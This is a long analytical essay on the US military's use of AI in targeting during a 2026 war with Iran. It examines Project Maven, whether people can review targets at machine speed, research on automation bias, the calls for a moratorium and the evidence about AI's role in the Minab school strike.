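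In *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”*, an April feature in The Nation, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) go much further. They write that the Pentagon is trying to eliminate "virtually all" of the normal controls on new technology, and that the haste will almost certainly produce flawed weapons and exorbitant prices. "Virtually all" is too strong, because law and policy still require tests and reviews. The feature offers historical analogies but no case of a flawed AI weapon.

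One of those analogies, to guided weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, is useful, though. After the war, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons needed one bomb per target. GAO found that forces had delivered an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed. The weapons may still have been worth having, but an outside auditor had to correct the claims about their precision. That is a good argument for independent evaluation of AI, whatever one thinks of the wider case against the program.

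### Field trials as a form of testing

Hegseth replies that delay also endangers soldiers. In a speech in November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning he would accept more failed purchases in return for better-equipped troops. The January memo gives no example of deaths that faster approval of an AI system would have prevented, but the general point is sound, and even a review that finds no faults takes time.

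Independent observers agree that the old system was poor. War on the Rocks (2025) called the purchasing process too slow for modern technology but warned that troops also need tools that work reliably in combat. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's testing policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing in rapid cycles. This finding supports Hegseth's complaint about the old process, but it is a weak reason to have fewer testers, since early and repeated testing takes more of their time.

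The quick field trials that Hegseth wants can be good operational tests, because real troops use the system for real work. They also find common faults efficiently. If a tool fails once in every 20 uses, 59 trials have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. But they have only about a 6 percent chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, and a rare fault in targeting software could kill many people.

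A field trial is also only a test if someone can establish the right answer afterwards. This is easy in an exercise, where the organisers know which vehicles are decoys, but in a war people have to go back over strikes and find out who was hit, which is what the civilian harm staff and their database were for. The Intercept reported that, on the day the inspector general's report came out, the commander overseeing the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. If that is right, the military can learn from combat how fast its AI works, but not reliably how often it gets civilians killed.

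The public cannot yet judge the experiments by their results either. The pace-setting projects were due to hold their first demonstrations in July, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

### Failures traced to missing tests

No public evidence yet links a specific failure of a US military AI system to a test the department skipped or cut short. Defense News says GAO's audit shows a risk, "not a confirmed case," of a system reaching troops with an undetected problem. Even Kane and Chaudhry do not blame an AI error for the strike on an Iranian school.

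The critics' main historical example, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, is awkward for them because, as they point out, Patriot had decades of testing behind it, so a lack of tests cannot be the whole explanation. A Defense Science Board task force found that its operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions stopped holding. The lesson is that testers should evaluate the crew and the machine together in situations the designers did not expect, which is slower and more expensive than running software on stored images.

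The lack of a confirmed failure is only modestly reassuring, because the department has lost many of the people who would find one. But Kane and Chaudhry go too far when they write that nobody "inside or outside the program" can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct, because outsiders cannot know what classified records contain. The Pentagon could answer much of this criticism by repeating the 18th Airborne Corps comparison using the current version of Maven and publishing the two percentages.

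## Whether people can check targets at machine speed

Two accuracy percentages would show how often Maven misidentifies an object, but not how many of its mistakes end in a strike, which depends on the people who review its proposals. The Pentagon says that a person always makes the final decision. The Red Cross and human rights groups reply that someone who approves proposals quickly and in bulk may be deciding very little. Both could be true of the same headquarters, and the figures published about the war on Iran don't show how much checking people did.

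### From data to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to spare analysts from watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that good image recognition had achieved little while analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens and a stack of PowerPoint slides (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said engineers therefore went to work alongside the troops and rebuilt the whole workflow. The resulting Maven Smart System runs on Palantir's software and has more than 50,000 users. Wilbanks and Chappell, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, date its use in targeting to at least 2019, when it supported the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

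Pieced together from public accounts, the path to a strike looks roughly like this:

1. *Collection.* Maven brings radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other intelligence onto one map.
2. *Detection.* Image-recognition models flag objects of interest, such as a missile launcher, and alert an analyst.
3. *Nomination.* Someone turns the detection into a proposed target, with a location and a reason for attacking it. Software can rank the proposals.
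4. *Planning.* Staff match the target with a weapon and an aircraft or ship. In Iran, according to press reports that Human Rights Watch cites, Anthropic's Claude helped identify priority targets and select munitions.
5. *Approval.* A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to attack.
6. *Assessment.* After the strike, analysts use Maven to judge the damage and draw up the next list.

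American targeting doctrine puts two human checks before approval. Intelligence staff vet the target by checking the evidence that it is what the file says it is. Other staff, with legal advice, then validate it by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. In a planned campaign, the commander usually approves a prioritised list. So "a human made the final decision" can describe an officer who spent an hour on one building or an officer who signed a list of several hundred targets, whether or not other people had checked them.

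Public documents do not show how these checks worked in Iran. Stanley's statement covers users, data and speed but does not mention who approves a strike. Congress didn't seem to know much more in the first days of the war. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, told NOTUS that a person is always in the loop. He may be right, but Rogers's answer suggests that Wittman was not relying on a committee finding.

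### The Red Cross's argument

In the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a speech to the UN Security Council, the organisation's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, set out the worry about decision support in a single sentence. Unpacked, it goes like this:

1. Software combines data from many sources in seconds and recommends targets to a commander.
2. It therefore produces recommendations faster, and in greater numbers, than people could produce them.
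3. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is automation bias.
4. So the person approving the recommendations may end up just "rubber-stamping" them, and the software replaces human judgment when it was supposed to support it.

The first two steps are hardly in dispute, since American officials boast of them. The third has experimental support. The conclusion is a warning about what "might" happen, and Droege does not say that it has happened in American forces. To show that it has, a critic needs evidence that reviewers had too little time or that they deferred too much to the system. These are separate problems, since a reviewer with plenty of time can still defer too much.

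The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch argues in its June briefing that a military that chooses a fast method of attack cannot use lack of time as an excuse for not checking targets. This seems right when the military chooses the pace, as in a planned opening bombardment, but the argument is weaker when a crew has found a missile launcher that is about to fire.

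### The strike figures and their sources

Three figures from the Iran war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, come up often in this debate, and some are better sourced than others.

The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from press reports. Wilbanks and Chappell write that US forces "reportedly selected" that many, ten times what they could process before Maven. Some of the selected targets may not have been struck.

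Stanley gave the second figure in a sworn declaration for a court case. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres in Mississippi, and the government wants the court to dismiss the suit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that xAI's Grok model, working through Maven, enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against "2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. The oath makes the number more credible, but the government was trying to show that the military needed Grok, so Stanley had reason to overstate the model's role. The quoted passage does not specify which 96 hours or what Grok did. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing does not say that Grok made battlefield decisions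 independently. Other reports credit Claude with much the same work in the same war.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* attributes the third figure, 13,000 targets in 38 days, to the White House. It lists 1,450 industrial sites, 1,500 air defences and 2,000 command posts, which leaves more than 8,000 targets undescribed. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets. A commentary from Fudan University notes that he had already linked Maven to the same total at a technology exhibition. "Enabled" could mean that the software found a target, or that someone used it to look up a map.

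People sometimes confuse a fourth number with these. In a joint statement in June, human rights groups mentioned nearly 2,000 targets in 48 hours, but that number includes Israeli strikes as well as American ones.

### The arithmetic

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a thousand targets a day works out at one every 86 seconds. It is a striking number, and a misleading one if a reader pictures a single officer with 86 seconds to decide. Many teams can work at once. If *k* teams share *n* targets over a period *T*, the average time each team has for a target is:

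*t* = *kT* / *n*

With 50 teams on duty around the clock, *t* is 50 × 86.4 seconds, or 72 minutes, and each team would handle 20 targets a day. The table gives the same calculation for all three figures. The team numbers are illustrations, because the Pentagon has not published the real ones.

| Figure | Source | Average interval | Time per target, 10 teams | Time per target, 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
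| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Press reports, in Wilbanks and Chappell | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley's declaration, in the U.S. Department of Justice motion | 173 seconds | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article | 253 seconds | 42 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

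The average pace over the whole campaign was about a third of the pace reported for the first day. A critic would therefore overstate the pace of the war by extrapolating from the first day, and an official's use of the campaign average would understate how busy that day was.

Adding teams helps only if they work on the step that limits the pace. Suppose 50 teams of analysts prepare files, but one of five lawyers on duty must approve each file. Each lawyer then has five times 86 seconds, or about seven minutes, for each file, no matter how many analysts there are. That may be plenty for a radar station that lawyers examined last year, but it is not much for a house in a crowded street.

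Many of the first day's targets were probably old ones, because air defences and command bunkers stay where they are and military planners keep files on them for years. If 900 of the 1,000 targets came from existing lists and each needed a fresh check of 20 minutes, those checks would take 18,000 minutes. Fifty teams have 72,000 minutes between them in a day, which would leave nine hours for each of the other 100 targets. On these assumptions, staff shortages would not explain a bad decision.

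The targets that most need a fresh check often allow little time for one. A mobile launcher may drive away after 15 minutes, and having more reviewers doesn't extend that limit. Old files have a different weakness, because a building's use can change after someone last checked it. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, which would be an example of this second problem.

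Officials' remarks about "seconds" also need to be read carefully. Stanley said that Maven had cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds", and a few paragraphs later that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". He evidently meant different steps but defined neither. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the war, talked about sifting large amounts of data in seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes him as also saying that humans will always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot, and when to shoot". In these remarks, neither man said that a person reviewed a target in seconds. Critics who quote "days into seconds" as a review time go beyond what Stanley said, though his wording encourages that reading.

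### The numbers that would settle it

The Pentagon could resolve much of this without revealing any targets. The most useful figure would be how long people spent reviewing each target at the slowest step, with separate figures for targets from old lists and targets found during the war. An average would not be enough, because a few long reviews can hide many short ones. It would also help to know how many targets Maven proposed first, rather than only stored or displayed.

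The rejection rate is harder to interpret. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 30 are wrong. Careful reviewers might catch 27 of those, and careless ones 10. If the careless reviewers reject only wrong targets, their rejection rate is 1 percent. An outsider who sees that 1 percent can't tell whether the software made 10 mistakes and reviewers caught them all, or it made 30 and reviewers missed 20.

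Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays to measure how many the screeners miss. A targeting staff could run a similar test in exercises by planting false targets among the real proposals. The Red Cross's worry would have come true in a unit whose reviewers, working at full speed, rejected only 15 of 50 false targets, but not in one whose reviewers rejected 48. No public record shows the Pentagon running such a test on Maven.

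The data needed to check past strikes may not exist. When reporters and researchers asked about AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If that is still the case, nobody can work out afterwards how well people checked the software in Iran. The Senate's draft defense bill would address this gap by making the military record the data and logic behind each target selection.

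The House committee's version of the defense bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 beyond weapons to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls that a "big change". On 2 November, eight months after the war began, outside experts Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) drew up basic questions in *Questions for Congress* for lawmakers to ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

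### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is a well-established effect. How large it is among trained targeting staff is much less certain.

In the classic experiment, published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, and the researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases. The same researchers found both kinds of error among professional airline pilots, so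 training and experience don't eliminate the problem.

A more recent experiment comes closer to targeting. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed volunteers a quick series of aerial images containing enemies and civilians. The volunteers then had to identify one of the images as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its own answer, which was random, and the volunteers could change theirs. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from around 70 percent to around 50, the rate expected from guessing.

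The volunteers were not soldiers, and they saw each image only briefly. They had no other evidence, so it was reasonable to listen to a second opinion when they were unsure. A targeting officer can usually ask for more imagery. But the less time the officer has, the more their position resembles that of the volunteers, which is why speed and bias are worse together than either is alone.

Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 rewrite of the weapons directive, has studied over-reliance on AI with Lauren Kahn. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on how difficult the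 task was and how the adviser's competence was described. These results suggest that over-reliance varies with what people know and have been told about the tool, although some of the campaigners' language implies that it is a fixed human trait that defeats any safeguard.

That makes training important, and the department's general training figures are not encouraging. Stanley reported that GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 personnel had been trained, about 2.5 percent of users. Most of those users do office work, and Maven's operators may be much better prepared, but he published no equivalent figure for Maven.

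### Language models in targeting

Maven once scored 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but the Pentagon has since added language models to it, so that score is weak evidence of how accurate the version in use during 2026 is. Stanley says that advanced AI is often more accurate than any analyst alone, but he gives no percentages. He can't expect people to take Maven's improvement on trust, though critics also can't assume that it still scores 60 percent.

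Few public tests have examined how language models choose targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 picked targets as military commanders. All three sometimes chose civilian objects. Llama did so about three and a half times per simulation and Gemini a little under once. The models were general-purpose versions with no military preparation, and by late 2026 they are well out of date. The difference between them is the most relevant finding now, because a military that replaces its model every few months could unintentionally change its error rate by that much.

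Drinkall's simulations also had no human reviewer. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that model testing generally has this weakness, because testing a model alone reveals little about how a tired officer in a hierarchy will use it under time pressure. The article adds that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to them. Unlike an image-recognition model that puts a box around a tank, a language model can explain fluently why the building next door must be a headquarters, and the explanation will sound just as convincing when it is wrong.

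Language models may also be used to check targets. According to Stanley, AI agents on GenAI.mil already provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" in place of static manuals. If a legal adviser consulted such an agent about a target that another model had proposed, the check would be less independent than it appeared, particularly if both models had learned from similar data. The House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source would prevent them from relying on AI alone for the facts about a target, but it might not prevent this for legal advice.

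### The comparison with Lavender

Critics' main example of rubber-stamping is Lavender, an Israeli system that gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published Yuval Abraham's investigation of the system. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some of them described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army's own sample had suggested Lavender was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence.

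Responsible Statecraft concludes that the humans in the loop were "laundering algorithmic decisions". If Abraham's sources were accurate, that conclusion is fair, and the case shows that a modern army can formally keep a human approval step while reducing the actual review to almost nothing.

Lavender is a weaker guide to what happened in Iran. It classified people, using indirect signs such as their contacts and phone use. The American targets that the White House has described were command posts, air defences and industrial sites, which analysts can often confirm by looking at them. Those categories leave most of the 13,000 unexplained, however, so outsiders cannot rule out that some were individuals. The 20 seconds is also the time Israeli officers said they actually spent on a target, whereas the 86 seconds is just a day divided by a thousand.

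Abraham's account also puts much of the blame on commanders. His sources said the army had approved the automatic adoption of Lavender's lists and did not require officers to examine why the system had chosen someone. Automation bias does not explain that policy. The relevant question for the United States is therefore whether any American commander has told reviewers how little checking is enough, which is not publicly known.

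### The Pentagon's reply

CNN reported that Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added, "AI is not making lethal decisions." CNN also noted that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. A promise to follow the law therefore doesn't commit the Pentagon to any particular amount of human review.

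Hegseth's reply answers a charge that Droege did not make. She accepts that a human user remains, but is concerned about how much that person contributes. Stanley's claim that Maven's tools "amplify human judgment" comes closer to addressing this, and there is a sensible argument for it. An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between eight screens has more time to consider whether the target is what it seems. Fatigue also causes mistakes, and the old method involved a lot of it.

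Whether this works depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. The tenfold increase in targets that Wilbanks and Chappell report suggests that in Iran much of that time went to striking more targets. If targets rose tenfold and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target got a tenth of the human time it had before. Some of the lost time had surely gone to clerical work. Stanley mentions a fourfold increase in Maven's users, so there may have been more reviewers, but he doesn't say what the new users do.

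Some military thinkers would say that careful review of every strike is feasible only in small wars. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent like China. He is probably right that a large war would force a faster pace, which is a reason to find out beforehand how many errors reviewers miss at that speed.

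The claim that AI can reduce civilian harm deserves more attention than critics usually give it. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), an article by an independent legal researcher on the Red Cross's blog, gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both a military base and a city. Without modelling, a commander knows only that a strike will cause a blackout of uncertain length. Software that simulates the grid could estimate how long the blackout would last and which hospitals and water pumps would fail. The commander would then find it harder to say that the harm was unforeseeable, so the tool could make the law more demanding in practice.

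The same software could hide harm. Geairon notes that data from war zones often omit the improvised repairs and informal supply routes that people come to depend on, and forecasts will not include damage that nobody has recorded. A commander who is given a neat probability may also be less likely to ask what is missing. She thinks the outcome depends less on technical performance than on whether staff document their reasoning and let others challenge it. Her examples are mostly civilian uses, such as managing power grids, because militaries publish little about how they use these tools.

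Droege is more hostile. She told the Security Council that promoters have always described new weapons as more humane, citing chemical weapons in the First World War and blinding lasers in the 1980s. She said today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation". The history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that AI caused the devastation, since an army that bombs a city heavily will destroy much of it with or without good software. The Pentagon has not published evidence for its side either. It could start by comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without these tools, but it has cut many of the staff who could do so.

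### The Lantos Commission hearing

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but cannot advance legislation, took up the subject. Five people testified, and the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists them:

- Amanda Klasing directs government relations at Amnesty International USA, which had called in June for a halt to AI in targeting.
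- Anna Mysyshyn is co-founder and director of the Institute for Innovative Governance.
- Steven Feldstein is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.
- Deborah Brown is deputy director for technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch, which had called for a moratorium the same month.
- Joe Chapa is a research fellow at the Applied Ethics Center of the University of Massachusetts Boston.

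Oliverio (2026) reported in the Military Times article *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing warned members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions in which AI plays a part. The Red Cross had already made the same point. None of the listed witnesses spoke for the Pentagon, so the hearing could not establish how American reviewers work.

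The papers submitted for the record have the same limitation. They include Abraham's article on Lavender, a New York Times report about a drone that killed three Ukrainians while "guided entirely by A.I.", and a study of how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI models. The UN and Red Cross documents are about military AI in general. Only the human rights groups' joint statement discusses American strikes at any length, and it draws on press reports and official remarks. The record is good evidence that the danger exists somewhere.

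### The calls for a moratorium

Human rights groups made two appeals in June that people often confuse. In one, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states met a set of conditions. Under these conditions, people must have meaningful control, including over speed and scale, which must stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". Systems must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and their data must be sound and lawfully gathered.

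Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which Access Now and other organisations also signed, goes further and calls on states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting, and on companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain". It says that no technical or procedural fix, including "a purported 'human in the loop'", can currently prevent the harm.

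The two appeals imply different things about reform. If the problem is that reviewers have too little time or trust the software too much, a military could in principle fix it with more reviewers, planted errors and a cap on the number of targets each person handles in a shift. Human Rights Watch's condition about cognitive capacity leaves room for such fixes, while the joint statement largely rules them out, at least for now. Its claim that no procedure can help goes further than the evidence supports. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that over-reliance varies with knowledge and circumstances, as one would expect if procedures can reduce it.

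Human Rights Watch's conditions may be nearly as strict in practice. No large neural network could meet a strict rule on explainability today, so that condition could turn a temporary moratorium into an indefinite one. "The basis for targeting decisions" also needs a definition. The phrase plainly covers software that nominates a building for attack, but it is unclear whether it covers software that flags a truck for an analyst, which Maven was doing years before anyone connected it to a language model.

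A halt would also have drawbacks that neither appeal addresses. Commanders would go on striking targets with slower tools and more tired analysts, and would lose simulations like the one Geairon describes. Whether civilians would be safer depends on whether commanders then attacked fewer targets or just checked them less well. The groups assume they would attack fewer. The history of bombing before AI gives some reason to doubt this, though the reported tenfold jump in capacity gives some reason to believe it.

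Both appeals also call for militaries to disclose how they use AI in attacks, and this demand is much better supported. The joint statement acknowledges that "much remains unclear" about AI's role in the strikes on Iran. People who think Maven saves lives and people who want it switched off both need data on its review times and error rates.

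## The Minab school strike as evidence about AI

On the first morning of the war with Iran, a missile that was almost certainly American destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Reporters have since learned a good deal about how the building became a target, so critics' warnings can be checked against a real event. People who cite the strike tend to treat three claims as one, though any of them could be true without the others: that AI chose the school, that AI had made the war too fast for anyone to catch the mistake, and that the Pentagon had got rid of the people who would have caught it.

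### The known facts

The strike took place on 28 February. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A father told the paper that he arrived at around 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children. He was waiting at the door when the missile hit, and his two sons, aged 7 and 8, died inside.

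Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, reports at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media have reported 182 deaths.

Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but on 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base on the same block. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates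 from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

The school had once been part of that base. A fence separating them went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. An American analyst had noticed the change by 2019, according to press reports that 25 senators summarised in a letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate (2026)). But the analyst recorded it in a digital tool not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

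In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen adds in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. These claims come from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them.

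### The unpublished investigation

A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the investigation's findings in April, and Central Command then held on to them. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the standard damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. His sources said not ordering it was unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the special investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

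As of June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars. But an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Asked in July whether he would release the findings, Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was still going on and the results would come out when the time was right, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Хегсет*, 2026). There was no sign of a published report by early December. In September, Iranian state television had described a Pentagon finding of a "cascade of preventable failures" (PressTV, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike*, 2026). That may well be accurate, but Iran is a party to the war, and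 critics would need a better source before quoting the phrase as an official conclusion.

### Whether AI chose the school

The claim that AI chose the school rests mostly on what software did in the campaign as a whole. According to the Post, Maven suggested and ranked targets and gave their precise coordinates. The school was on an American target list, so Maven may have put it there. "Chose" could mean that AI labelled the building as military, picked it out of an old database for this war, or ranked it high enough for a first-day strike.

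AI almost certainly did not create the label. The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. The Times reported that the DIA's data already marked the building as military when Central Command received it. If the press accounts of the 2019 remark are right, American intelligence listed the site as a naval facility at least seven years before the war, and long before the military used Claude.

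Officials told the Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. They said that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike was probably the result of a common human error. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor much the same. These statements are some evidence that AI was not the cause, but they were made within three weeks of the strike, and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in protecting Maven's reputation.

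It is much less clear how the building got from the database onto the list for 28 February. A former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if this one was not already on a list. But planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them. Its sources also disagreed about what planners thought they were hitting. One said planners had identified the building as a factory, which may be a different mistake from failing to update an entry for a naval base.

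Most of the writers who connect the strike with AI have been fairly careful, though a reader could easily infer a stronger claim than any of them makes. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell noted that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and used it to illustrate what can happen when safeguards fail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* shows the ruined school beside an account of Maven, but the caption attributes the strike to the United States without mentioning software.

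That is also a risk with The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, whose full headline adds that the military missed a note about a school. The article itself attributes the mistake to the missed note and the unconnected databases. Livingstone's article reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Experience in Ukraine can help explain how such mistakes happen, but not which software, if any, affected this target.

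### Why a data error does not clear Maven

Outdated data led to deadly strikes long before the military had AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were out of date. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three Chinese citizens. The Minab strike closely resembles this one, and it can be explained without assuming an AI fault.

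This does not show that Maven had no part in the Minab strike. A planner who opened a paper file in 1999 might have seen the date on the map. On Maven's combined map, a wrong entry can look as reliable as one an analyst checked yesterday. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a similar argument, which appeared on Substack and then in the Guardian. According to that argument, no language model was responsible; Maven took over the old classification, and a very fast software-supported process carried it forward without anyone verifying it. This account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction from outside the military.

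If Maven displayed the reported warnings and commanders went ahead anyway, the software did what it should and the failure was human. If the warnings stayed in another database and Maven showed the target without them, the system's design contributed to the deaths, even if every AI model in it worked as intended. Public accounts do not specify which screens the commanders saw.

Maven's image recognition might also have helped to prevent the strike, since the sports field was visible from above. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have saved the school, so its absence supports criticism of how the Pentagon used AI but hardly supports using less of it.

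### Whether there was too little time

The claim about tempo has better support. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the campaign's speed and scale. Another said the volume of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. The word "expediency" also supports this claim.

But the building was a fixed target that had been a school for years, and the senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. If planners had three weeks to compare each of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets with recent imagery, at 20 minutes per target, the work would take about 333 hours. That is about 16 hours a day, which two analysts could cover. At two hours per target, they would need 12 analysts. The Times reports that the DIA and the agency that handles satellite imagery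 have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Those analysts had other work, and some targets came in late, but it is hard to believe that nobody could have found time for the checks.

Commanders who bypass a warning have received it, and their decision may show that they were in a hurry, but not that the hurry was unavoidable. The Decoder notes that vetting is optional under current doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first strikes of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether anyone requested vetting.

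It is also unclear whether AI set the pace of the campaign. Political and military leaders decided when the war would start and how hard to hit on the first day. Given the reported tenfold rise in capacity, it is reasonable to infer that AI may have led them to plan for more targets than they could otherwise have handled, which would have left more old entries to recheck. But Iran's navy was one of the campaign's main objectives, so even a shorter list might well have included the base and, with it, the school.

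### Whether weaker civilian protection let it through

Hegseth's cuts to the civilian harm staff came before the strike, and several critics connect the two. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports the preliminary finding alongside those cuts. Wes Bryant, a former adviser on precision warfare at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, goes further in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. He lists checks that somebody should have made, such as whether the site was still military and whether civilians were in it, and says that "none of that happened".

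Bryant knows the work, though he has a stake in defending his former office. He lists checks that planners failed to make, but he does not show that the staff Hegseth removed would have made them at Minab. To show that, a critic would need to find a post or procedure that covered Central Command's target lists and that the cuts had eliminated by February 2026.

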